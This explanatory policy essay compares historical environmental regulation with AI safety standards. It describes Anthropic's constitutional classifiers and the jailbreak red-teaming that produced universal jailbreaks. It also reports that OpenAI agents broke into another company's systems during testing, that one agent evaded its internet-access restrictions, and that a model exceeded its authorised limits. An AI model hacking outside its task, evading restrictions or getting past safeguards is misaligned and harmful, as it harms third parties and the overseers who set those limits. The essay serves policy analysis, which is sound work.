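*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces how US sulphur rules tightened in the 1970s. In 1971 the EPA limited sulphur emissions from new plants. Plants could comply by installing scrubbers, cleaning their coal or burning coal with less sulphur. Utilities sued, arguing that scrubbers weren't well enough proven, and the industry predicted bankruptcies. The threat of regulation became more credible in 1976, when utilities lost a related Supreme Court case over whether existing plants could merely adjust their operations to the weather. A stricter rule in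 1979 required new plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulphur, depending on their coal.

Deposits clogged early scrubbers so badly that workers sometimes had to shut a unit down after a few days and clear it with jackhammers or dynamite. But the number of American companies selling scrubbers grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Each time the total electricity from plants with scrubbers doubled, the cost of running the scrubbers fell by 17 percent. By 1989 the best scrubbers removed 95 percent of the sulphur. The cost of building a scrubber to do the same job halved over about twenty years.

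Inventors filed at most four relevant patents a year before 1970 and at least 76 every year afterwards. Filings peaked around new laws and in 1988, when companies expected a law on acid rain that Congress didn't pass. The timing of these events explained 64 percent of the year-to-year variation in one set of patents and 39 percent in a broader set, where government research spending explained 4 percent. That last figure probably understates the effect of public money, because Taylor and colleagues also say a test plant the EPA funded in 1972 was key to today's scrubbers.

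The 1979 rule also affected what people tried to invent. Commercial methods of cleaning coal before burning it removed less than 30 percent of its sulphur, so they could no longer satisfy the rule for new plants, and new patents on them fell sharply. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, notes that the scrubber requirement, the strictest part of the rule, was also meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal by discouraging utilities from switching to cleaner coal.

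In 1990 Congress replaced the scrubber requirement with tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and could sell any they had left over. This gave plants a reason to remove more than 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. For a plant that would emit 10,000 tons a year without a scrubber, raising removal from 90 to 95 percent cut emissions by another 500 tons. At a permit price of $100 a ton, that cut was worth $50,000 a year to the plant, which would have gained nothing from it under the old rule.

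Popp found this difference in data on 180 scrubbers. Among the scrubbers that plants installed under the 90 percent rule, 44 percent removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur and only 17 percent removed more. Many of the rest were at plants that burned low-sulphur coal and had an easier target. Among scrubbers from the permit period, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent. Patents from before 1990 had made scrubbers cheaper to run but had no measurable effect on how much sulphur they removed, while patents from the 1990s both lowered running costs and increased sulphur removal.

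Taylor and colleagues nevertheless judge that the evidence doesn't favour permits as a spur to innovation, because most of the gains in performance and cost came before 1990. They look at the best scrubbers on the market, whereas Popp looks at the ones American plants chose to install. A 95 percent scrubber was available in 1989, but a plant that only had to reach 90 percent had little reason to buy one, so the mandate unintentionally acted as a cap.

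Patenting also fell after 1990, probably in part because many plants no longer needed scrubbers. Popp cites an estimate that 55 percent of the reductions in 1995 came from switching fuel, mostly to low-sulphur coal that had become cheaper to transport. The permits also ruined the prospects of a cheaper "dry" type of scrubber, which companies had developed in the 1980s because they expected Congress to require moderate cuts at every plant. When the threat of regulation is used to encourage research but the details are uncertain, companies may prepare for a different rule from the one that arrives.

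The two policies are hard to compare fairly because permits came after two decades of mandates had made scrubbers a mature product, with less left to invent. An AI regulator could avoid the 90 percent problem without permits by rewarding developers for results beyond the minimum.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol began as a fairly modest compromise and became much stricter after governments signed it. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The largest producer, DuPont, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but cut back its search around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

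When serious talks began in 1986, the United States wanted to eventually cut CFCs by up to 95 percent, while the European Community, whose producers exported a lot of them, wanted little more than a freeze. The September 1987 agreement required a 50 percent cut by the end of the 1990s. Countries could achieve much of that with known measures, such as using other propellants in spray cans and recycling refrigerants, but a complete ban would require chemicals that nobody yet made commercially.

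Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. American producers had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 their lobby group supported international limits. The large chemical companies had a good chance of selling the substitutes, and a worldwide rule would keep foreign rivals from undercutting them with cheap CFCs. In March 1988, after scientists reported new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

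Substitutes then arrived quickly. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small partner presented a solvent made from citrus fruit and other plants that could clean circuit boards. By the early 1990s, DuPont and its British competitor ICI were making a new refrigerant, HFC-134a. Hart thinks chemical companies chose to innovate partly because they expected to find compounds that would work in existing kinds of air conditioner. These companies also spent a larger share of revenue on research than most manufacturers did. In spray cans, some of the alternatives turned out to be cheaper than CFCs, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso.

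As substitutes appeared, governments tightened the rules. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Panels of experts, many of them engineers from companies that used CFCs, advised governments on which uses had workable alternatives. The treaty lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on substances it already covers, and the new limits bind every member. Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

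Better technology led to a stricter rule, which looks like the ratchet effect. But companies kept inventing, since a CFC producer with a substitute profited when the rule became stricter because its customers then had to buy the new product.

HFC-134a, one of the first substitutes, spares the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce HFCs too. Hart reports that American manufacturers planned to spend $5 billion over a decade on the next generation of refrigeration technology, and that an industry report recommended a firm timetable to protect that investment.

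### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25 percent less than in 1995. European governments had wanted 120 grams. The European Commission accepted the promise instead of proposing a law, but said it would legislate if the industry missed the target. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009.

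Carmakers didn't need a breakthrough to meet the target. Direct-injection diesel engines already used much less fuel than petrol engines, and carmakers could also have sold smaller and lighter cars. They mostly chose diesel, whose share of new cars rose from less than a quarter in 1995 to more than half in 2007. Engines became more efficient, but cars also became heavier and more powerful, which offset part of the gain.

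In 2008 the average new car in the EU emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre, around 17 percent less than in 1995. That was roughly two thirds of the cut carmakers had promised.

The promise was weak mainly because it covered the industry as a whole and set no target for each company, so a company that sold large cars could leave the work to others. By 2006 Fiat's cars averaged close to 140 grams, while BMW's averaged about 180. Only the threat of a law backed the promise, and the Commission didn't announce that it would legislate until 2007. German carmakers, which sold many large cars, then fought over how strict the law should be.

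The 2009 law set the 130-gram target for 2015. It gave each company its own limit based on the weight of its cars, with fines of up to €95 per car for each gram over the limit. Official emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year from 1995 to 2008, then by nearly 5 grams a year from 2008 to 2015, when they reached just under 120 grams, well below the target.

Much of this progress appeared only in laboratory tests. Between 2001 and 2015, the official average fell from 170 to 120 grams, but emissions on the road fell only from about 187 to 168. Cars emitted roughly 10% more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 40% more in 2015. The binding law made carmakers work harder to lower their test results, but some of that work went into doing well on the test rather than cutting emissions on the road.

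### What the successful cases had in common

Five conditions seem to separate the cases that went well from those that didn't.

| Case | Credible penalty | Target within reach of research | Others could profit from a solution | Measurable result | Deadline could move without disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic converter | Yes, up to $10,000 per car | Yes, but late for nitrogen oxides | Yes, makers of catalysts and ceramics | Yes, grams per mile | Yes, by five or six years |
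| Zero-emission mandate | Weaker after each revision | Not by 1998 | Few, without a stable market | Yes, cars sold | No, the board dropped the early quotas |
| Scrubbers | Yes, once utilities had lost in court | Yes | Yes, up to sixteen sellers | Yes, share of sulphur removed | Little need, as the rule covered new plants |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, trade restrictions | Yes, in stages | Yes, chemical companies | Yes, tons produced and traded | Yes, governments brought it forward |
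| European carmakers' promise | No, only a possible law | Yes | Yes, makers of diesel parts | Only in the laboratory | No, a law replaced it |

The failures had different causes. European carmakers knew how to reach the 140-gram target, but no individual company would be penalized if the industry missed it. California's penalty was real at first, but carmakers couldn't have developed a good enough battery by 1998, however much they spent. A larger penalty would probably have helped in Europe but made little difference in California.

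The deadlines also changed in different ways. When Congress gave carmakers more time in 1977, it set new dates, and the interim limits still required them to make progress. California's board removed its quotas for five years, so a supplier could reasonably wonder whether the next date would last. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could tighten a modest first target once they knew more. A negotiated standard is more likely to survive that kind of change than an early failure.

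Hart's review of the research lists twelve conditions and warns that none of them, alone or combined, guarantees innovation. Most of the five above are on his list in some form. His list also includes regulators who understand the technology and conditions that depend on the industry, such as spare money for research and moderate competition.

These five cases can't prove that any of the conditions matters. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. The cases are also famous, and historians are less likely to study a strict rule that companies quietly met with existing equipment, or one that a court struck down before anyone invented anything. Much of the research on the three American cases comes from one group at Carnegie Mellon University. Hounshell co-wrote the main studies of both scrubbers and catalytic converters,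 and Gerard and Lave were his colleagues.

Whether a standard is "within reach of research" is also much easier to judge afterwards. Carmakers were wrong when they said the 1970 targets were impossible, but largely right when they said the same about electric cars in the 1990s. A regulator that relied only on their statements couldn't have told the difference. California did get independent advice from a battery panel, but five years after the board had set the quotas.

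### Which conditions are harder to meet for AI

Measurement is probably the biggest difficulty. A laboratory can measure a car's emissions by running it on rollers, but to be 95 percent confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. Automated testing makes that feasible for some kinds of misuse, but real attackers change their methods after each failure, so their attempts don't resemble a fixed test. The European car figures show how much test results can differ from real-world emissions, even though emissions are simple to measure.

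It is also less clear which AI safety targets research can reach. In 1970 chemists already knew that metals could turn carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and engineers had to make this work cheaply in a moving car. Nobody has a comparable starting point for proving that an advanced model will never pursue harmful goals. A rule that demanded such a proof by a fixed date could end up like California's first quotas. A narrower target, such as the EU Code's goal of keeping out a skilled team with €1 million, is closer to the problem that the catalytic converter solved.

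Outside suppliers have fewer opportunities in AI than they had in these industries. A ceramics company could sell its product to every carmaker, but often only the developer can retrain an AI model or change its internal workings. Specialist firms can still sell evaluations, monitoring and security equipment. The shortage of mature evaluators that developers complained about in Europe may not be permanent, since only one American company sold scrubbers before the rules created a market for them.

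Whether a penalty is credible depends mostly on political will, and AI standards differ widely on this. A fine under the EU's AI Act could hurt any developer. The White House accord is closer to the European carmakers' promise, but it lacks the threat the carmakers faced from their regulator, which had said it would propose a law if they failed.

Extending a deadline may be more dangerous for AI than it was for cars. New cars in America did not meet the full exhaust limits until eleven years after the law passed, and an AI safeguard that took as long might suit only models that nobody uses any more. Carmakers kept selling dirtier cars during the extra time, and the harm grew steadily each year. If the danger from AI is a single catastrophe, it could happen during a delay of even one year. A regulator could instead let the deadline for a safeguard move but forbid the release of the models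 that need it until it works, so that the developer bears the cost of the delay.

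## Have AI safety standards produced new safety techniques?

A safety standard seems to have contributed a lot to at least one new safety technique. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to build better filters against questions about weapons. But Anthropic wrote this voluntary policy for itself, no government negotiated it, and nearly all the evidence about its effects comes from people at Anthropic.

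A voluntary safety policy can still show what happens inside a company that has a target to meet. SB 53 and the EU Code both require developers to write and follow similar frameworks. But a voluntary policy can't show how a reluctant developer would respond to the same target. A company that volunteers for a standard probably wanted to do some of what it requires, and can rewrite the standard later, as Anthropic did.

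### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. It called each set of safeguards an "AI Safety Level", or ASL. The ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would be like.

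Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first policy of its kind and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. They say Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wanted the policies to make developers work urgently on safeguards and to serve as trials of practices that regulators might later require. He says a long voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

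By October 2024, Anthropic had planned four layers of defence for ASL-3, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). One layer was a set of classifiers, models that would check requests and answers in real time. The company said its teams were already building them.

### How the filters work

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of getting past this training. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a field, so a beginner could use one to get help through a long technical process. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to block universal jailbreaks with separate models that only look for dangerous material.

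The researchers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the main model may and may not discuss. It might permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then uses the list to write many example questions and answers, both harmless and harmful. The researchers vary the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and imitating known jailbreaks. They train the classifiers on these examples and on additional harmless questions, so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything about chemistry.

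One classifier reads the user's request, and a second reads the answer while the main model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if this exceeds a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore start reading before the system has checked the whole answer. If a new danger appears, the researchers can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

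### What the tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The researchers built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. The refusal rate for users' ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This version had faced only automated attacks.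 Human attackers had tested the strict early version, so the good results come from two different systems.

In February 2025 the company let the public attack a guarded model for a week. The model held out for five days, but by the end four participants had got it to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find that out only by following the instructions.

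A second generation followed in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) attributed part of the remaining weakness to the first system's separate classifiers for requests and answers, since an answer may look innocent without the question. They replaced the two with an "exchange" classifier that evaluates both together. This halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but required about 50 percent more computation.

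They then split the work into two stages to save money. A small classifier checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier that costs about three times as much. If the small classifier costs 1 unit per conversation and passes on a tenth of them, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 if the larger classifier checked everything. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check.

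In the final design, the first check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already calculates while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In the table, a vulnerability counts as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attempts by attackers | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 1) |
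|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1.5 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.28 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computing cost at roughly 1 percent and its refusals of harmless requests at 0.05 percent.

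The savings are much better established than the gain in robustness. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first generation, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. They would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time, so the lower rate could be luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the prizes and questions changed between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using a lot of effort and automated tools.

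*Constitutional Classifiers++* later appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. But the figures are still self-reported, because reviewers can't normally repeat 1,700 hours of attacks on a company's private system.

The second generation would count as safety innovation even if it were no more robust than the first, because it costs about a twenty-fifth as much.

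### What the policy contributed

Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that they did the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. In its review of the policy two and a half years after adopting it, Anthropic (2026) gave these classifiers as its main example of success. Karnofsky goes further, arguing that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, and that Anthropic wouldn't have reached this level of jailbreak resistance without something very like it.

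He attributes much of the effect to coordination. Many people with other priorities have to cooperate to make a filter work. Engineers have to build it into the product and keep its running costs low. Someone has to answer customers whose harmless requests it blocks, and decide which biologists deserve an exemption. Other companies that offer Anthropic's models have to run the same filters. The policy gave everyone a shared goal, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was responsible for pursuing it.

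Publishing a report on the safeguards also helped, which is some support for process standards. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and explained publicly why it thought they were good enough. According to Karnofsky, when people later proposed changing the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Karnofsky helped design this kind of policy, so he has a reason to think well of it. But he says he isn't sure the filters deserved all the attention they got, and he is quite critical of the policy's effect on security.

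The ASL-3 security standard was meant to keep thieves from copying a model's parameters. Karnofsky credits it with increasing the company's capacity for security work. It also led to a big effort to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes the parameters harder to steal because they form a very large file. He thinks this effort was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew people away from less glamorous improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack.

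In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He said the number was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. It doesn't confirm Karnofsky's worry, because a company can't be blamed for missing flaws that nobody could have found a few years earlier.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees. Anthropic settled the matter in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.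 A regulator might have refused this change, or might have delayed a model's release over a requirement nobody could meet.

### The targets that were out of reach

The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, didn't have the same effect. People at Anthropic generally understood them to mean protecting models against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. RAND says its highest security level, aimed at the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible."

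Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared. He saw no way for the company to meet the requirements in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. The company could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security step by step and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

A harsher penalty might not have helped. Suppose, for example, that missing a target costs a company 100 and a research project costs 10. If the project raises the chance of meeting the target from 30 to 80 percent, it saves the company an expected 50 and is worth doing. If it raises the chance from 0 to 5 percent, it saves only 5, less than its cost. Doubling the penalty to 200 would only make the project break even in the second case, but it would double the company's incentive to weaken the target or deny that it applies.

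Karnofsky says he felt the second kind of pressure. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, its policy would have called for a pause or slowdown, so the company had an enormous incentive to conclude that the model hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

It was also hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that stronger models were released before the trials finished.

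In this respect, ASL-3 resembles the rules that led to the catalytic converter, while the higher levels resemble California's first quotas for electric cars. Karnofsky concludes that a target should be ambitious but achievable.

### The 2026 revision

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security at RAND's fourth level, meant to stop theft by states, moved to the industry recommendations, as did the requirement to make a strong case that a highly capable model is safe. Anthropic argued that if it alone slowed down, less careful developers would take the lead, and the world might be no safer.

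The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't promise to meet. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally.

Many critics saw version 3.0 as a retreat. Williams and Freund were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic would also largely be judging its own performance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, covers an exchange with Amodei in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin described version 3.0 as abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

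Williams and Freund ended up with a more favourable view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, because the old policy's escape clause let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in use, and that it had promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that was more effective and cost about the same.

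The revision certainly made Anthropic's promises less strict. Whether it reduced safety depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the stricter promises, and nobody can check that now.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) suggests how little a company may promise even after a success. It commits Anthropic to filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the standard of early 2025, although the second generation was already available at a small fraction of the cost. Anthropic does say that it will keep its protections at least as strong over time. But if a regulator copied this wording, the minimum requirement would be below the best current practice.

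### Whether softer goals work

One of the Roadmap's first goals, a research problem, was to make Anthropic's own staff and tools at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its prize programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and had only "moderate confidence" of success. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, after comparing the system's results with those of prize programmes held between April and September.

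This is probably the best sign that a target without a penalty can lead to new techniques. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. It also said at the start that it had a technical path in mind, so the research may well have happened anyway.

Another goal was easier to meet. Anthropic promised to launch "moonshot" security projects, and reported less than six weeks after version 3.0 that it had done so. A company can launch a project without learning anything useful from it. Anthropic then replaced this goal with more detailed ones.

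The new policy may also have made it easier to admit that a threshold had been crossed. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The announcement fits Karnofsky's argument that companies will be more honest about risk when the consequences of honesty are milder. But Anthropic made it in a filing with the American financial regulator, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks.

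Later that month, Amodei said in an essay that Anthropic would postpone training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the essay announced a pause in the general release of new models. Postponing training and pausing release are different measures, since a company can train a model without releasing it.

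Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to delay a model by about six weeks for safety reasons. That counts against the idea that developers slow down only when a rule forces them to. But Karnofsky had thought that meeting the old requirements might take years, far longer than this delay.

### OpenAI's thresholds and incidents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties safeguards to capability levels. In February 2026 the company treated a coding model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level, and began releasing the model two days later.

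The Critical level led mainly to restrictions. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In August, OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Anthropic's October 2024 plan already included both classifiers and restricted access, so neither was a new type of safeguard. OpenAI's versions may include inventions, but the company doesn't seem to have published measurements like those for Anthropic's filters.

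Incidents led to longer interruptions. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools until it had more safeguards. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

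A pause like this can encourage research, because every week without a working safeguard costs the company money. But stopping work isn't itself a safety technique, and it is too early to tell what OpenAI's engineers invented in the meantime. In August, OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack while deciding whether Astra met the Critical threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack or the threshold led to a particular control.

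### Techniques from the EU Code and state laws

There is no well-documented case so far of a developer inventing a safety technique because of the EU Code, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic credits its own policy for the classifiers and mentions these laws only as examples of rules that policies like its own helped inform.

The order of events supports this. Anthropic published the first classifiers in February 2025, five months before the final EU Code and seven months before California's law. Company practice seems to have influenced the laws more than the laws have influenced techniques. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, and that they can much more easily require what developers already do.

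The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the laws don't encourage invention. The European Commission couldn't enforce the Code's underlying duties until August 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A developer might also keep a new security technique secret, or never say which law prompted it. But in several of the older industries, inventors responded to rules well before they took effect, and no such response to the EU Code is publicly known.

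The laws have led to new documents, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal duties and is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks. But a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to put their boldest goals in a different document.

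### What else could explain the new techniques

Commercial demand probably explains some of the second generation's success. If running a model costs $100 million a year, the first filters would add about $24 million and the final ones about $1 million. Customers also dislike having harmless requests refused. So Anthropic had good business reasons to make its filters cheaper and more selective.

But a company that only wanted to save money could have switched the filters off and saved the whole $24 million. Anthropic probably kept them because of the policy. If so, the cost of complying led its engineers to look for a cheaper way to block dangerous answers, as the weak version of the Porter hypothesis predicts.

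Reputation is harder to separate from the policy, because the main penalty for breaking the policy was embarrassment. Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, and its reputation would have suffered if one of its models had helped someone make a weapon. It might have built strong filters for that reason alone. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed aggressive biological filtering among the costly choices the company had made for safety, though he admitted that people could find an ulterior motive for each of them.

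Incidents don't explain the first classifiers well, since Anthropic built them in advance, for capabilities its models might not yet have had. Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses much better. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in November, but he decided on it after several months of public alarm about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

The research might also have happened without any policy. Computer scientists have known for more than ten years that carefully designed inputs can fool AI models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite work on probes that goes back to 2016. Other companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, followed policies of their own, or reached the same idea independently. In that last case, the policy may only have brought the classifiers forward by a year or two.

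### How to tell these explanations apart

Dated internal records would help most. Anthropic's plans and budgets from 2023 and 2024 should show whether managers assigned people to the classifiers because a model was approaching the ASL-3 threshold, or whether the project had started earlier for commercial reasons. The AI Office could ask for such records in its requests for information.

Researchers could also compare risks that a policy covers with similar risks that it doesn't. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons but still covered chemical and biological weapons. If independent testers found that the filters for all four were equally strong in 2025, but that those for chemical and biological weapons had improved much more by 2027, that would suggest the policy mattered, because commercial pressure and the company's reputation should have affected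 all four similarly. The test would be less convincing if Anthropic had dropped the two risks because it already considered them less serious.

Comparing developers is less promising because there are only a few frontier developers, and they watch each other closely. If one invents a safeguard because of a rule and the others copy it, the companies will look alike even though the rule had a large effect.

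Before a new requirement takes effect, a regulator could ask each developer to deposit a confidential list of the safeguards it is working on, with the date it expects to finish each one. A few years later, independent researchers could check which new techniques weren't on any list and which listed ones were finished early. A developer might list projects it had hardly started so that the regulator would get less credit for them, but the regulator could ask for the names of the people working on each project and the money already spent.
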